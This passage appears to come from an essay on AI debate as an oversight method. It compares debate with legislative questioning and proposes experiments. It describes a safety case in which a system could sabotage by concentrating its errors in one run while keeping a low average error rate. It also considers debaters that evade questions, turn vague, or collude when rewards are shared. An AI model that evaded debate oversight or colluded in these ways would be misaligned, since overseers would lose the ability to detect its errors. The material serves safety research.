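2. A system that plays this well gives correct answers almost all the time.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause serious harm.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on evidence that the debaters aren't holding back, a protocol that prevents obfuscated arguments, and human judges without large systematic errors. Step 4 depends on the setting. Suppose the system takes 200 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage needs ten bad actions in a run. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more bad actions in a run is about one in 25,000. But a system that concentrated its errors in one run could behave perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth, and still have an average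 error rate of 1%.

The developer therefore has to keep retraining the system and prevent it from coordinating across runs. Buhl and colleagues also recommend adding independent evidence, such as tests that tempt the system to misbehave and studies of its internal workings. They don't think current techniques can support a strong safety argument of this kind.

The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements, which take up much of a legislature's time. It also covers only settings where a few mistakes are tolerable. A parliament deciding whether to go to war has no such margin for error, and neither would an AI system controlling something equally dangerous.

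### Experiments that would test the comparison

Researchers could turn the main findings about legislatures into experiments on AI debate:

| Finding in legislatures | Experiment with AI debaters | Result that would suggest it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Members perform more when they can't change the decision | Train debaters with judges who are more or less committed to an answer in advance | Debaters make fewer checkable claims to the more committed judges |
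| Listeners miss answers that avoid the question | Train debaters to question each other, and tell half the judges to check for a reply | Evasion grows during training, but less with judges who check |
| Clear false answers are riskier than vague ones | Penalise false claims, with or without a penalty for not answering | Debaters become vaguer when only false claims cost them |
| Documents can settle what testimony can't | Run identical debates with and without software that verifies quotations | Judges are more accurate with verified quotations |
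| Questioners get further by staying on one point | Divide the same number of words between one line of questions or several | One long line exposes more errors |
| "Helpful" questions leave nobody in opposition | Plant errors that both debaters know about, and give them a partly shared reward | Debaters mention fewer errors as the shared part grows |
| Agencies repeat somewhat fewer failings after hearings | Train a system with debates on randomly chosen subjects only | Errors fall more on those subjects than on others |

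Experiments on AI debate need a judge who is weaker than the debaters, and researchers have to create that gap artificially. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a trade-off between two ways of doing this. Hiding information from the judge leaves its reasoning intact, but a future gap between people and AI systems will probably involve more than missing information. Using a weaker model as the judge reproduces more of that future gap, but the model may reason too poorly to follow the debate, and it may fail in different ways from a person.

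The experiment on randomly chosen subjects could test whether the prospect of scrutiny improves behaviour by itself, which the studies of Congress couldn't do. AI developers could train one copy of the system with debates on those subjects and a second copy without any debates. If the first copy also made fewer errors than the second on subjects it had never debated, scrutiny would have improved answers that nobody examined.
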